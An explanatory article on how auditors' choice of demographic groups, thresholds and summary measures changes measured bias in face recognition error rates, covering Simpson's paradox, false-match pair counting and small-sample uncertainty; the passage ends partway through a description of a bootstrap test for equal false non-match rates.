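# How the choice of demographic groups changes measured bias in face recognition

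## How face recognition errors are measured, and where groups enter

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies use it to check passports, and police use it to search stored custody photographs for a suspect. It makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. To measure these differences, auditors sort the people in a test by race, sex, age, skin tone or a combination of these, then compare the groups' error rates. Auditors choose the groups, and their choice affects how much bias they measure. One model, run once on one set of images, can have nearly equal error rates for men and women but very unequal rates across eight groups defined by sex and region of birth.

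### From two faces to a match

Kotwal and Marcel (2025), in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, describe the usual steps for comparing two face images. The software finds the face in each image and aligns it to a standard position. A neural network turns each face into an embedding (also called a template), a compact list of numbers that represents its features. The software then calculates a similarity score from how close the two embeddings are, often using the angle between them. If the score is at or above a threshold the operator set beforehand, the software declares a match.

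The score can look like a probability but isn't one, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that tests this software, notes in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, others 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, so an auditor can't use a threshold of 0.8 in one product to interpret a threshold of 0.8 in another.

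Tests of one-to-one comparison use pairs of images that show either the same person or two different people. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that the software fails to match, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that it matches.

In an invented test, software compares 1,000 same-person pairs and 1,000 different-person pairs. With the threshold at 0.80, 30 same-person pairs score too low to match and 5 different-person pairs score high enough to match, so the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 3% and the false match rate (FMR) is 0.5%. If the threshold is lowered to 0.70, only 10 same-person pairs fail to match, but 40 different-person pairs match, so FNMR is 1% and FMR is 4%. Both rates changed even though the software and photographs stayed the same, so an error rate is hard to interpret without its threshold.

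### Searching a database

In a police search, the software compares one photograph, the probe, with every image in a database and returns the highest-scoring candidates. Among searches for people in the database, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share that return the right person. Among searches for people not in the database, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share that return any candidate.

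*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, evaluates the Cognitec software that runs searches on the UK's Police National Database. The testers ran 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were among about 180,000 stored images, and 3,914 searches with the person's photograph left out.

With the threshold at 0.90, the software never returned a candidate for an absent person, but it found only 91.9% of the people who were present. At 0.80, it found 99.0% of them (TPIR) and returned a candidate in 2.7% of searches for absent people (FPIR). At 0.70, TPIR rose to 99.8% and FPIR to 32.6%.

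Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 raises TPIR by seven percentage points and FPIR by less than three. Lowering it further to 0.70 adds less than one point of TPIR but thirty points of FPIR.

A search gives the software many more chances to be wrong than a single comparison does. If a search amounted to N independent comparisons, its FPIR, the chance of at least one false match, would be 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. With an FMR of 0.00003 and 10,000 stored images, that is about 26%. Some products don't search this way, so testers have to measure their FPIR directly.

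The two kinds of error also hurt different people. Patrick Grother, who led NIST's 2019 demographic study, pointed out that a false negative on a phone means the user has to try again, while a false positive in a database search puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny.

### Where groups come in

A deployed system normally applies one threshold to everybody because, as NIST explains, it usually cannot adjust to the person in the photograph. But scores are not equally high for everybody, so one threshold can produce different error rates in different groups.

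Suppose that half the pairs in each pile of the invented test show women and half show men. At a threshold of 0.80, 4 of the 5 false matches are between women, so FMR is 0.8% for women and 0.2% for men. Of the 30 false non-matches, 10 are women's and 20 are men's, so FNMR is 2% for women and 4% for men. The software serves women worse on false matches and men worse on false non-matches, so an auditor has to say which error is at issue before naming a worst-off group.

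Groups also enter earlier, when testers make up the pairs. A young man and an old woman are easy to tell apart, so a test with many such pairs would make FMR look low for everyone. NIST therefore says that the two people in a different-person pair should share sex, age and ethnicity, a practice that Kotwal and Marcel call yoking. Under this rule, changing the groups can change which comparisons count. A Korean woman and an Indian woman make a valid pair if the group is "Asian women", but not if the groups are "East Asian women" and "South Asian women". Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, drew 10,000 comparisons from a public benchmark. About 2,750 of them crossed ethnic groups and about 2,500 crossed the sexes, so sorting by ethnicity left a different set of comparisons outside every group than sorting by sex did.

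In a database search, a group with more people in the database offers more chances of a false match, so its false positive identification rate (FPIR) partly depends on how many of its members are enrolled. In NIST's demographic search test, the database holds 94,115 East Asian women and 10,675 West African women.

A partition divides the tested people into groups so that each person belongs to exactly one group. Men and women form a partition if the records contain only those two labels. Granularity is how finely a partition divides people. For example, "Asian" is coarser than "East Asian" and "South Asian". An intersectional group, such as Black women aged 21 to 29, is defined by two or more attributes.

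NIST's search test uses eight intersectional groups, formed by combining two sexes with four regions of birth. NIST uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity because it has no finer records. The regions are a compromise between two sensible aims. NIST merges countries to get larger samples and make the results easier to read, but it doesn't merge all of Asia because it considers people there too different in appearance.

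### Boiling many rates down to one number

A list of error rates for more than a handful of groups is hard to take in, so auditors report a summary. Four groups, A to D, might have FMRs of 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.4% and 1.0%.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | highest rate minus lowest | 0.8 percentage points |
| Ratio | highest rate divided by lowest | 5 |
| Standard deviation across groups | typical distance of the four rates from their mean of 0.5% | 0.3 percentage points |
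| Worst group | highest rate | 1.0% (group D) |
| Worst group over geometric mean | 1.0 ÷ 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Gini coefficient | average difference between groups, divided by twice the mean | 0.3 |

The gap and the ratio can move in opposite directions. If the threshold in the invented test of men and women is lowered to 0.70, and 28 of the 40 false matches are among women, the gap in FMR grows from 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points while the ratio shrinks from 4 to about 2.3. Öztürk and colleagues also ran into a practical problem with the ratio. When the best group's FMR is near zero, a trivial difference produces an enormous ratio, and at zero the ratio is undefined.

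A summary measure of bias can also make an inaccurate model look fair. Öztürk and colleagues tested AI models that accept both images and text, prompting each to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two faces were to belong to the same person. They compared the models at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal. FaceLLM-8B, the only model with special training in face analysis, was the most accurate, with an error rate of about 5%, and had the smallest gap between ethnic groups. Yet its Gini coefficient was worse than that of Qwen2-VL-2B (0.092 against 0.059), which got about a third of comparisons wrong. Qwen2-VL-2B had the better coefficient because its error rates were high for every group.

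Each line of the table starts from the four rates, which can't be calculated until someone has chosen the four groups. Merging A with D replaces their two rates with a single weighted average, which can behave in odd ways. The number of groups can also appear in the formula itself. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) introduced a measure based on the Gini coefficient, and the version that Kotwal and Marcel give multiplies the coefficient by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of groups. With four groups, this turns the 0.3 above into 0.4.

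NIST's web page *FRTE Demographics*, which covers one-to-one comparison, uses different sets of groups to find the worst false match rate (FMR) and the worst false non-match rate (FNMR). The worst FMR is the highest among 50 combinations of region, age band and sex (five regions, five age bands, two sexes), while the worst FNMR is the highest among regions of birth only. Comparing the two ratios therefore means comparing a fine division of people with a coarse one. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), at least requires testers to write down their groups before they run the test.

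### *Gender Shades*

Intersectional evaluation of face software began with a study of a different task. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", partly so that a labelling error of one step would seldom matter. The error rates, in per cent, were these:

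| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Darker women made up 21.3% of the portraits and more than 60% of each product's errors. Breaking the results down by sex alone or skin type alone would not have shown how badly the products did with them. Face++ had over three times the error rate on darker faces as on lighter ones, but practically no difference among men, so the gap came almost entirely from errors on women. Face++ also had the largest gap of the three products by sex (20.6 points) and the smallest by skin type (11.8).

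To check whether poorer photographs of the African subjects explained the result, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were more uniform. Darker women again had the highest error rates, from 23.8% to 36.0%. The subset included only about 27 lighter women, so their error rate of 0.0% on all three products is less reliable.

*Gender Shades* tested gender classification, though people often cite it as proof that face recognition is biased. A gender classifier assigns one of two labels to a single photograph, so it produces no similarity score and no false match. Software can get a woman's sex wrong and still match two pictures of her correctly. Buolamwini and Gebru were clear about this and left identification and verification to future work. The study's error rates are also long out of date. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*,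 found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, cutting the error on darker women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The study's lasting contribution is its method of crossing two attributes and examining the results for each combination.

### Four kinds of reversal

A reversal is a change of partition that flips a conclusion about bias while the model, images and threshold stay the same. Changing the threshold or the summary can also flip a conclusion, as the invented test showed, and separating these causes takes care. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) describes experiments that vary both the grouping and the threshold, but they use celebrity photographs without demographic labels, so the groups are only proxies for demographic groups.

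Four conclusions can flip, and the cases below are all hypothetical.

- Which of two groups is worse. Women have a higher FMR than men overall, but a lower one than men of the same age in every age band.
- The order among several groups. Black people have the highest FMR, followed by Asian people and then white people. Once the auditor splits the Asian group, East Asian people move to the top and South Asian people to the bottom.
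- The verdict of fair or unfair. A buyer accepts any gap below one percentage point. The software passes when the groups are men and women, and fails when they are eight combinations of sex and region. ISO/IEC sets no acceptable limit, so the line is the buyer's or the regulator's to draw.
- Which of two models is fairer. Model X has the smaller gap by sex and model Y has the smaller gap by race, so an agency that wants the fairer product buys a different one depending on which audit it commissioned.

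A flipped verdict is the easiest of these to produce, because sampling error alone tends to widen the measured gap as groups become smaller and more numerous. A change in which group fares worse needs more explanation, and it matters more to the people affected because it changes who has grounds to complain.

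## What merging and splitting groups does to error rates

Chance explains some reversals, but others would happen even if auditors knew each group's error rate exactly from testing everyone. If we ignore chance for now, the effect of merging or splitting groups depends on which rate auditors measure, because the false match rate (FMR) follows different arithmetic from the false non-match rate (FNMR) and the two search rates.

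### Rates that behave like averages

FNMR is a simple proportion of same-person pairs. Each of these pairs shows only one person, so it falls into exactly one group of any partition. When an auditor merges two groups, their pairs go into one pile, and the merged rate is an average of the two old rates:

FNMR of the merged group = w₁ × FNMR₁ + w₂ × FNMR₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the shares of the pile that came from each group. Each additional group adds a term. The two search rates work the same way, as long as every search runs against the same database. For the true positive identification rate (TPIR), the weights are shares of the searches for people in the database, and for the false positive identification rate (FPIR), they are shares of the searches for people who aren't in it.

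A merged group's error rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. Suppose FNMR is 3.0% for Black people, 2.0% for Asian people and 1.5% for white people, and that half of the Asian group's pairs show East Asian people, at 3.5%, and half show South Asian people, at 0.5%. If the Asian group is split, East Asian people have the highest rate and South Asian people the lowest, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates grows from 1.5 to 3.0 percentage points.

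Splitting groups either widens the true gap between the highest and lowest error rates or leaves it unchanged, and the same goes for their ratio. A group's error rate is a weighted average of its parts' rates, so at least one part of the highest-rate group has a rate as high or higher, and at least one part of the lowest-rate group has a rate as low or lower. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proves the result for ratios in decisions generally, showing that the ratio between the highest and lowest rates across combinations of attributes is at least as large as the ratio across any one of those attributes.

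Splitting groups can widen the gap in error rates or leave it unchanged, but never narrow it. A buyer who accepts gaps below one percentage point may therefore see a product go from pass to fail when the auditor splits groups, but never from fail to pass. Similarly, if NIST split regions by age and sex for FNMR on its one-to-one web page, as it does for FMR, the true worst rate could only rise or stay the same. This doesn't hold when neither set of groups subdivides the other. Switching from "men and women" to "Black and white", for example, regroups everybody, so the gap may widen or narrow.

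The effect of a small group's high error rate on the merged rate depends on the group's share of the pairs. In one test on police photographs, NIST used 362,816 same-person pairs of white women, 263,910 of Black women and 10,995 of Asian women. If these groups were merged, Asian women would contribute 1.7% of the pairs, so a rise of ten percentage points in their FNMR would raise the rate for all the women by less than 0.2 percentage points.

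Other summaries can fall when an auditor splits a group. If three groups have error rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, the standard deviation across them is 0.82 percentage points. Splitting the middle group into two parts that both have a rate of 2% lowers the standard deviation to 0.71, although nobody's error rate has changed and the gap is still two points. The Gini coefficient also falls, from 0.22 to 0.19. Both summaries count every group equally, so the split makes them count the 2% rate twice. A standard deviation weighted by group size never falls after a split.

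The choice of summary also matters more as the number of groups grows. In *Beyond Base Metric*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 random sets of group rates and ranked them from fairest to least fair under several summaries. The rankings mostly agreed with four groups (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) but agreed less with eight (0.49 to 0.79). The researchers also trained seven models on census data, compared them across ten combinations of sex and race, and found that each model was the fairest under at least one summary.

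### Simpson's paradox

Splitting can also make two groups swap places. In this invented test, each sex contributes 10,000 same-person pairs:

| Age | Women's pairs | Women's errors | Women's FNMR | Men's pairs | Men's errors | Men's FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 3,000 | 30 | 1.0% | 8,000 | 96 | 1.2% |
| Old | 7,000 | 280 | 4.0% | 2,000 | 90 | 4.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 310 | 3.1% | 10,000 | 186 | 1.86% |

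Women have a lower false non-match rate (FNMR) than men in both age bands but a higher one overall. The software makes more of these errors on older faces, and 70% of the women's pairs show older people, compared with 20% of the men's. The women's overall rate is therefore closer to their rate for older people, and the men's is closer to their rate for younger people.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The standard example is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the fall of 1973. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) reports that the university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) broke the figures down by department. According to *Using Simpson's Paradox to Discover Interesting Patterns in Behavioral Data* (2018), this breakdown showed women at parity with men, with a slight advantage in some departments.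 A larger share of women than men had applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

The swap in the invented test can happen only if error rates differ by age and the two sexes have different age mixes. Young people make up 80% of the men's pairs, so women have the higher overall error rate unless young people make up at least about 71% of theirs. If both sexes had the same age mix, women would have the lower error rate whatever that mix was. An auditor can calculate the rates for a shared mix. Weighting the age bands equally within each sex gives an FNMR of 2.5% for women and 2.85% for men.

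The right comparison depends on what the auditor wants to know. If travellers at a border gate had exactly these ages, women would fail to match more often than men, and the overall rates would be accurate for that gate. To find out whether the software handles women's faces worse, an auditor should compare women with men of the same age. If the ages merely reflect whose photographs the testers could get, the overall rates can't be used to settle either question.

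The age explanation doesn't show that the software is fair, either. Berkeley applicants arguably chose their departments, but people don't choose their age, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) counts age as a demographic factor in its own right. Splitting by age suggests that the software disadvantages older people rather than women, and the gap grows from 1.24 percentage points between two groups to 3.5 among four. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* gives a similar example of admissions to an imaginary university. Gender A has the higher admission rate within each of two races, but gender B has the higher rate overall. The ratio between the highest and lowest rejection rates is about 1.3 by gender, 2.4 by race and 4.5 across the four combinations. The averaging rule therefore holds even when merging groups reverses which gender has the higher admission rate.

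### Equal by sex, equal by race, unequal in combination

In the next example, all four combinations of race and sex contribute the same number of same-person pairs. The entries are FNMRs:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| White | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Both races | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Separate audits by sex and by race find no gap, but an audit by combinations of sex and race finds that the software fails Black men and white women three times as often as it fails everyone else.

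Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Their example is a classifier that gives a positive label to all Black men and all white women and nobody else. It accepts exactly half of each sex and half of each race. They report that standard training methods can produce similar violations on real data without anyone intending them.

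The equality in the table depends on group sizes. Suppose Black men contribute 40% of the pairs, Black women 10%, and white women and white men 25% each. The same software would then have an FNMR of 2.6% for Black people and 2.0% for white people, and an audit by race would show a difference.

The choice of groups can also change which of two products is fairer. A rival product might have an FNMR of 2.0% for women and 2.5% for men, whatever their race. Its gap is half a percentage point whether people are grouped by sex alone or by sex and race combined. The first product's gap is zero by sex but two points by sex and race combined, so it is fairer than the rival only when people are grouped by sex alone.

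Auditors would save a lot of work if they could calculate error rates for combinations of attributes from the rates for single attributes. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) shows when this is possible. The paper measures unfairness as the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates. If attributes such as sex and race are statistically independent in the tested population, and also among the cases with any given outcome, the logarithms for the single attributes add up, so the ratios multiply. For example, if the error rate is 1.5 times as high for one sex as for the other, and twice as high for the race with the highest rate as for the race with the lowest, then the highest rate for any combination of sex and race is three times the lowest.

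The two-by-two table meets the first condition but not the second. Sex and race are independent among the tested pairs, since all four combinations have the same number of pairs. They are not independent among the errors, because Black men and white women account for three quarters of them. Multiplying the single-attribute ratios gives 1 × 1 = 1, while the true ratio is 3.

Molina and Loiseau concede that real data almost never meet both conditions. For other cases they prove a bound with an extra term, which grows as the attributes become more dependent. The bound holds for all but a chosen fraction of randomly drawn comparisons between people. They tested it on US census records with eight attributes at a time. The plain sum of the logarithms came reasonably close to the true value on average, but the guaranteed bounds were too loose to be very useful. So small gaps by sex and by race don't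 guarantee small gaps between combinations of the two. The reverse does hold for FNMR. If no two combinations differ by more than half a point, then neither do the sexes or the races.

Kearns and colleagues point out that if groups can be split without limit, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. If all the failed pairs are in one group and the rest are in another, the gap in error rates is 100 percentage points, even if the software makes only one error. They therefore consider only groups that an auditor can define from protected attributes, without looking at the results. The number of groups still grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations.

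To keep tiny groups from dominating the result, Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's distance from the overall rate by its share of the population. In the two-by-two table, each combination is one point from the overall rate and makes up a quarter of the pairs, so each scores 0.25. A group with 1% of the pairs and a rate ten points above the overall rate would score only 0.1. Molina and Loiseau object that this leaves minorities unprotected, since it allows a small enough group to have any error rate. This objection is strong for face recognition, where the groups that worry auditors are often small, though Molina and Loiseau's own bound also sets aside a fraction of comparisons. Another drawback of weighting by size is that splitting a group can lower the score. A group with half the pairs and a rate one point above the overall rate scores 0.5, but if it is split into two equal parts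 with the same rate, each scores 0.25.

### False matches involve two people

Unlike a same-person pair, a different-person pair can contain members of two groups. Suppose a group consists of subgroups A and B, and a tester compares everyone in the group with everyone else in it. Some pairs contain two people from A, some two from B, and some one from each. If the tester splits the group into A and B, the results no longer include the mixed pairs, because they belong to neither subgroup.

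If A makes up a share w_A of a large group, a randomly chosen pair contains two people from A with probability w_A², and two from B with probability w_B². It is mixed with probability 2 × w_A × w_B, because the person from A can come first or second. The group's FMR is therefore:

FMR = w_A² × FMR_AA + w_B² × FMR_BB + 2 × w_A × w_B × FMR_AB

where FMR_AB is the rate for mixed pairs. With more subgroups, the formula has one squared term for each subgroup k and one doubled term for each two subgroups j and k:

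FMR = sum of w_k² × FMR_kk + 2 × sum of w_j × w_k × FMR_jk

The merged rate is an average that includes the mixed rate as well as each subgroup's own rate. A low mixed rate can therefore pull the merged rate below both subgroups' own rates. The mixed rate should be low, because in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) found that all five commercial products they tested gave higher similarity scores to different people who shared a race and gender.

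With 10,000 people in each subgroup, the numbers might look like this:

| Pairs | Number of pairs | FMR | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from A | about 50 million | 0.0001 | 5,000 |
| Both from B | about 50 million | 0.0001 | 5,000 |
| One from each | 100 million | 0.00001 | 1,000 |
| Merged group | about 200 million | 0.000055 | 11,000 |

A third group, C, has an FMR of 0.00006. C looks worse off than the merged group, whose FMR is 0.000055. Once the auditor splits the merged group, A and B each have an FMR of 0.0001, and C looks best off. If C's FMR were 0.0001 instead, it would be 1.8 times the merged group's, and splitting would remove the gap because all three groups would have the same rate. Splitting could never remove a gap in FNMR this way.

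How far the merged rate falls depends on each subgroup's share of the merged group. At 90% A and 10% B, the merged rate is about 0.000084, so C, at 0.00006, has the lowest rate whether A and B are merged or separate. The merged rate drops below C's only if the larger subgroup makes up less than two thirds of the merged group. Merging more subgroups lowers the rate further. Five equal subgroups, with the same rates within and across them as A and B, have a merged rate of 0.000028. A label such as "Asian" that covers many dissimilar populations can therefore have a low FMR because a large share of its pairs combine people from different populations, such as a Korean woman and an Indian woman, who are easy to tell apart.

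Merging two subgroups of equal size cannot bring the FMR below both subgroups' rates if one rate is at least three times the other. In *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) measured an FMR almost four times as high among women as among men, and false matches were about ten times rarer between the sexes than within them. Merging equal numbers of those men and women would give an FMR between the men's rate and the women's.

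Researchers can divide pairs this way by any label attached to the photographs. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) sorts each demographic group's pairs of photos of different people by whether gender classification software was right about both photos, only one or neither. It argues that pairs with one correct classification should have the lowest FMR.

### When the pair-counting formula applies

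The formula applies when a group's FMR covers every pair that can be made within that group. If the tester fixes the pairs in advance, FMR behaves like FNMR again. In its test on police photographs, NIST compared only people of the same sex and race, using about 3 million different-person pairs for each of six groups. Pooling the pairs from two of those groups adds no mixed pairs, so the merged FMR is a plain average of the two rates. Under that design, merging A and B would give an FMR of 0.0001.

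The same software could thus have an FMR of 0.000055 or 0.0001 for the same merged group, so a reader needs to know how the tester chose the pairs. For photographs from immigration offices, NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019) gives FMR under eight pairing rules, from random pairs to pairs who share country, sex and age. The figure of 0.000055 is the correct chance of a false match between two random members of the merged group. But a person who travels on someone else's passport will probably pick one whose owner looks similar, so 0.0001 is the better guide to that risk.

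Searches against a fixed, mixed database also follow the averaging rule. Each search uses one person's photograph, so it belongs to one group, and the photograph is compared with the same stored images however the auditor divides people up. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives a way to estimate a group's FPIR for software that compares the photograph with every stored image. The number of people from each group in the database is multiplied by the FMR between that group and the searched person's group, and the results are added. This works as long as the total is small.

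A hypothetical database has 100 people from each of groups A, B and C. The FMR is 0.0001 within A and within B, 0.00006 within C, and 0.00001 between any two groups. For a search from A, the estimated chance of a false match is 100 × 0.0001 + 200 × 0.00001, or 1.2%. It is also 1.2% for a search from B, and 0.8% for a search from C. Merging A and B leaves their rate at 1.2%, still higher than C's. But in a one-to-one test that used all pairs within each group, the same merger would make the combined group's FMR lower than C's.

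This holds only if the database stays the same. Drozdowski and colleagues found that women, who had the higher FMR, also had the higher FPIR when the database was half female, but that men had the higher FPIR when it was 90% male. The groups were men and women throughout, so the reversal came from the change in the database, not from a change in the grouping. The estimate above fails for the minority of products that don't search by separate comparisons, but the averaging rule still holds for them because it requires only that each search count once, in one group.

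## How chance creates and hides differences in small groups

Auditors test a sample of people rather than everyone, so luck affects every rate they report. If a group's true false non-match rate (FNMR) is 2%, then 1,000 same-person pairs should produce about 20 errors, but 15 or 26 would be unremarkable. The standard error gives the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

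The standard error of a measured error rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of independent pairs. At a true rate of 2%, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points with 10,000 pairs, 0.44 with 1,000 and 1.4 with 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs. As long as errors aren't too rare, the measured rate falls within about two standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time, and testers use this to calculate an ordinary 95% confidence interval.

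### Why finer partitions show larger gaps

Suppose a tester has 10,000 same-person pairs, and the software's true FNMR is 2% for everybody. If the tester forms two groups of 5,000, one will nearly always come out slightly worse. The gap can't be negative, so luck in either direction adds to it. It averages 0.22 points even though the true gap is zero. With more groups, the average rises quickly:

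| Groups | Pairs in each | Standard error of each rate (points) | Average measured gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.44 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.63 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.4 | 6.2 |

Splitting the pairs into more groups leaves fewer in each, which makes each group's rate noisier. More groups also give more chances of an extreme result. A buyer who rejects any gap of one point or more would almost never reject this software after a test comparing men and women. With eight equal groups, the average gap is 1.1 points, so the buyer would reject it more often than not.

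Splitting groups never narrows the measured gap in FNMR, even if the new groups have the same true rate. A wider gap after a split is therefore weak evidence of bias by itself.

Other summaries have the same problem. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved that sampling error inflates the variance across groups, the average distance from the mean and the largest distance from the mean. They also simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 equal groups, and every summary they tried, including the gap and the ratio, came out too high on average. In their example, a company compares a model's performance across 15 age groups and 40 languages. The company could conclude that language matters more than age simply because there are more languages.

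### When a group has no errors

If a group has no errors in a test and the tester puts that measured rate of zero into the formula, the standard error is also zero. That would mean the measured rate is perfectly certain, even after a test of five pairs.

When a system makes no errors on a group, the number of tests determines how high its true error rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the true rate is probably below 3/n. After 300 tests with no errors, the upper limit is about 1%. For the roughly 27 lighter-skinned South African women in *Gender Shades*, on whom the products made no errors, it is about 11%.

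### Why people count and not image pairs

These formulas apply only to independent pairs, and pairs of photographs of the same person are not independent. If a man has grown a beard since his first photograph, for example, several of his pairs may fail together. Some results from British police tests are based on errors involving a single person. If each person contributes m pairs, and the results for any two of that person's pairs have a correlation of ρ, the squared standard error is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With 1,000 people, ten pairs each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The 10,000 pairs then give as much information as about 3,600 independent ones, and the average gap among ten equal groups rises from 1.36 to about 2.3 points. With a correlation of 1, they would give only as much information as 1,000 independent pairs, one for each person.

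Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, worked out that when everyone in a test has the same number of photographs, the variance of the measured FNMR is the variance of people's individual error rates divided by the number of people. More photographs of each person make the individual rates more precise, but they don't make the people in the sample more typical of their group.

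The false match rate (FMR) is harder, because everyone appears in many different-person pairs. A man with a common sort of face may produce false matches with dozens of others. If a test compares all G people with one another, the squared standard error of the FMR is:

(2 × V + 4 × (G − 2) × C) ÷ (G × (G − 1))

V is the variance of the false match rate from one pair of people to the next, and C is the covariance between two pairs that share a person. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people, G, so the V term shrinks as 1/G². The C term shrinks only as 1/G, so in a large test the number of people determines the precision.

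Fifty people with five photographs each yield 30,625 different-person pairs. Fogliato and colleagues simulated a test of this size in which two algorithms had the same true false match rate (FMR) of 10%. A tester who treated the pairs as independent could have concluded that one algorithm was worse. Confidence intervals calculated as if the pairs were independent missed the true rate more often as the number of people grew, because they narrowed faster than the real uncertainty did.

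### Bootstrap intervals and where they fail

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula. The tester draws a new sample from the original one, putting each item back after drawing it, and recalculates the rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the 95% confidence interval.

For face recognition, testers should resample people, keeping all of each person's photographs together. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) resamples pairs instead and acknowledges that this can understate the variance because the same people appear in many pairs. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) resamples people 2,000 times and resets the threshold each time, which matters when testers choose the threshold from the same photographs, because the threshold then also depends partly on chance. Many studies report no interval, and *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (2025)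 notes that biometrics researchers rarely have to report uncertainty to publish.

Resampling people doesn't give a useful confidence interval when errors are very rare. If 50 people contribute ten same-person pairs each and the true false non-match rate is 0.1%, tests of this size will average half an error, and most will have none. If a test has no errors, every resample also has none, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

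Fogliato and colleagues recommend a Wilson interval, which contains the true error rates that would make the measured rate unsurprising. It therefore has some width even when no errors are measured. Because the same person can appear in several pairs, they calculate the interval with a smaller effective number in place of the number of pairs. For 50 people with no errors, the interval runs from zero to about 7%.

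The researchers also drew groups of 50 people from MORPH, a collection of about 400,000 police photographs. The adjusted Wilson interval did better than the bootstrap at very low error rates, but at an FNMR of 1% every method's intervals missed the true rate too often. One possible reason is that photographs taken on the same day share a camera and lighting, so even photographs of different people aren't fully independent. The researchers' recommendation covers only one-to-one comparison, and they left intervals for database searches as an open problem.

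### Subtracting the expected noise

Chance inflates the variance across groups by a known amount, so testers can remove it. Lum and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Calculate the variance of the measured group rates.
2. Square each group's standard error and take the average of the squares.
3. Subtract the average from the variance.
4. If the answer is negative, replace it with zero.

Suppose the measured rates of ten groups, each with 1,000 pairs, average about 2% and have a standard deviation of 0.60 percentage points. Their variance is 0.36, and the average squared standard error is about 0.20. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.16, so the estimated standard deviation of the true rates is 0.40 points, a third less than the measured one.

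A bootstrap interval for this estimate needs a larger correction, because the original sample already contains chance variation and resampling adds more. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with equal true performance. In 1,000 runs, the 95% intervals never included the true variance, either without correction or with the single correction. With a double correction, 99.7% of the intervals included it. When true performance varied from 10% to 90%, the intervals included the true variance in 15.4% of runs without correction, 67.6% with the single correction and 94.9% with the double correction.

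On census data, the share of high earners that a model for predicting high incomes identified appeared to differ by race and by age. After the double correction, the intervals for these differences included zero, so chance could explain them.

The subtraction is accurate only if the standard errors are. In face recognition, these have to account for repeated photographs of the same people, or the tester will subtract too little. The result also measures the spread across all groups, so an agency can't use it to identify the group for which its software works worst.

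### Testing for equal FNMR

Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, wanted a test that policymakers could understand. It produces a margin of error like the one in an opinion poll:

1. Calculate the FNMR for everyone and for each category, such as women or people over 45.
2. Draw a new sample of people with replacement, keeping each person's categories, attempts and errors.
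3. Recalculate each category's FNMR, and record the largest change from its original value in any category.
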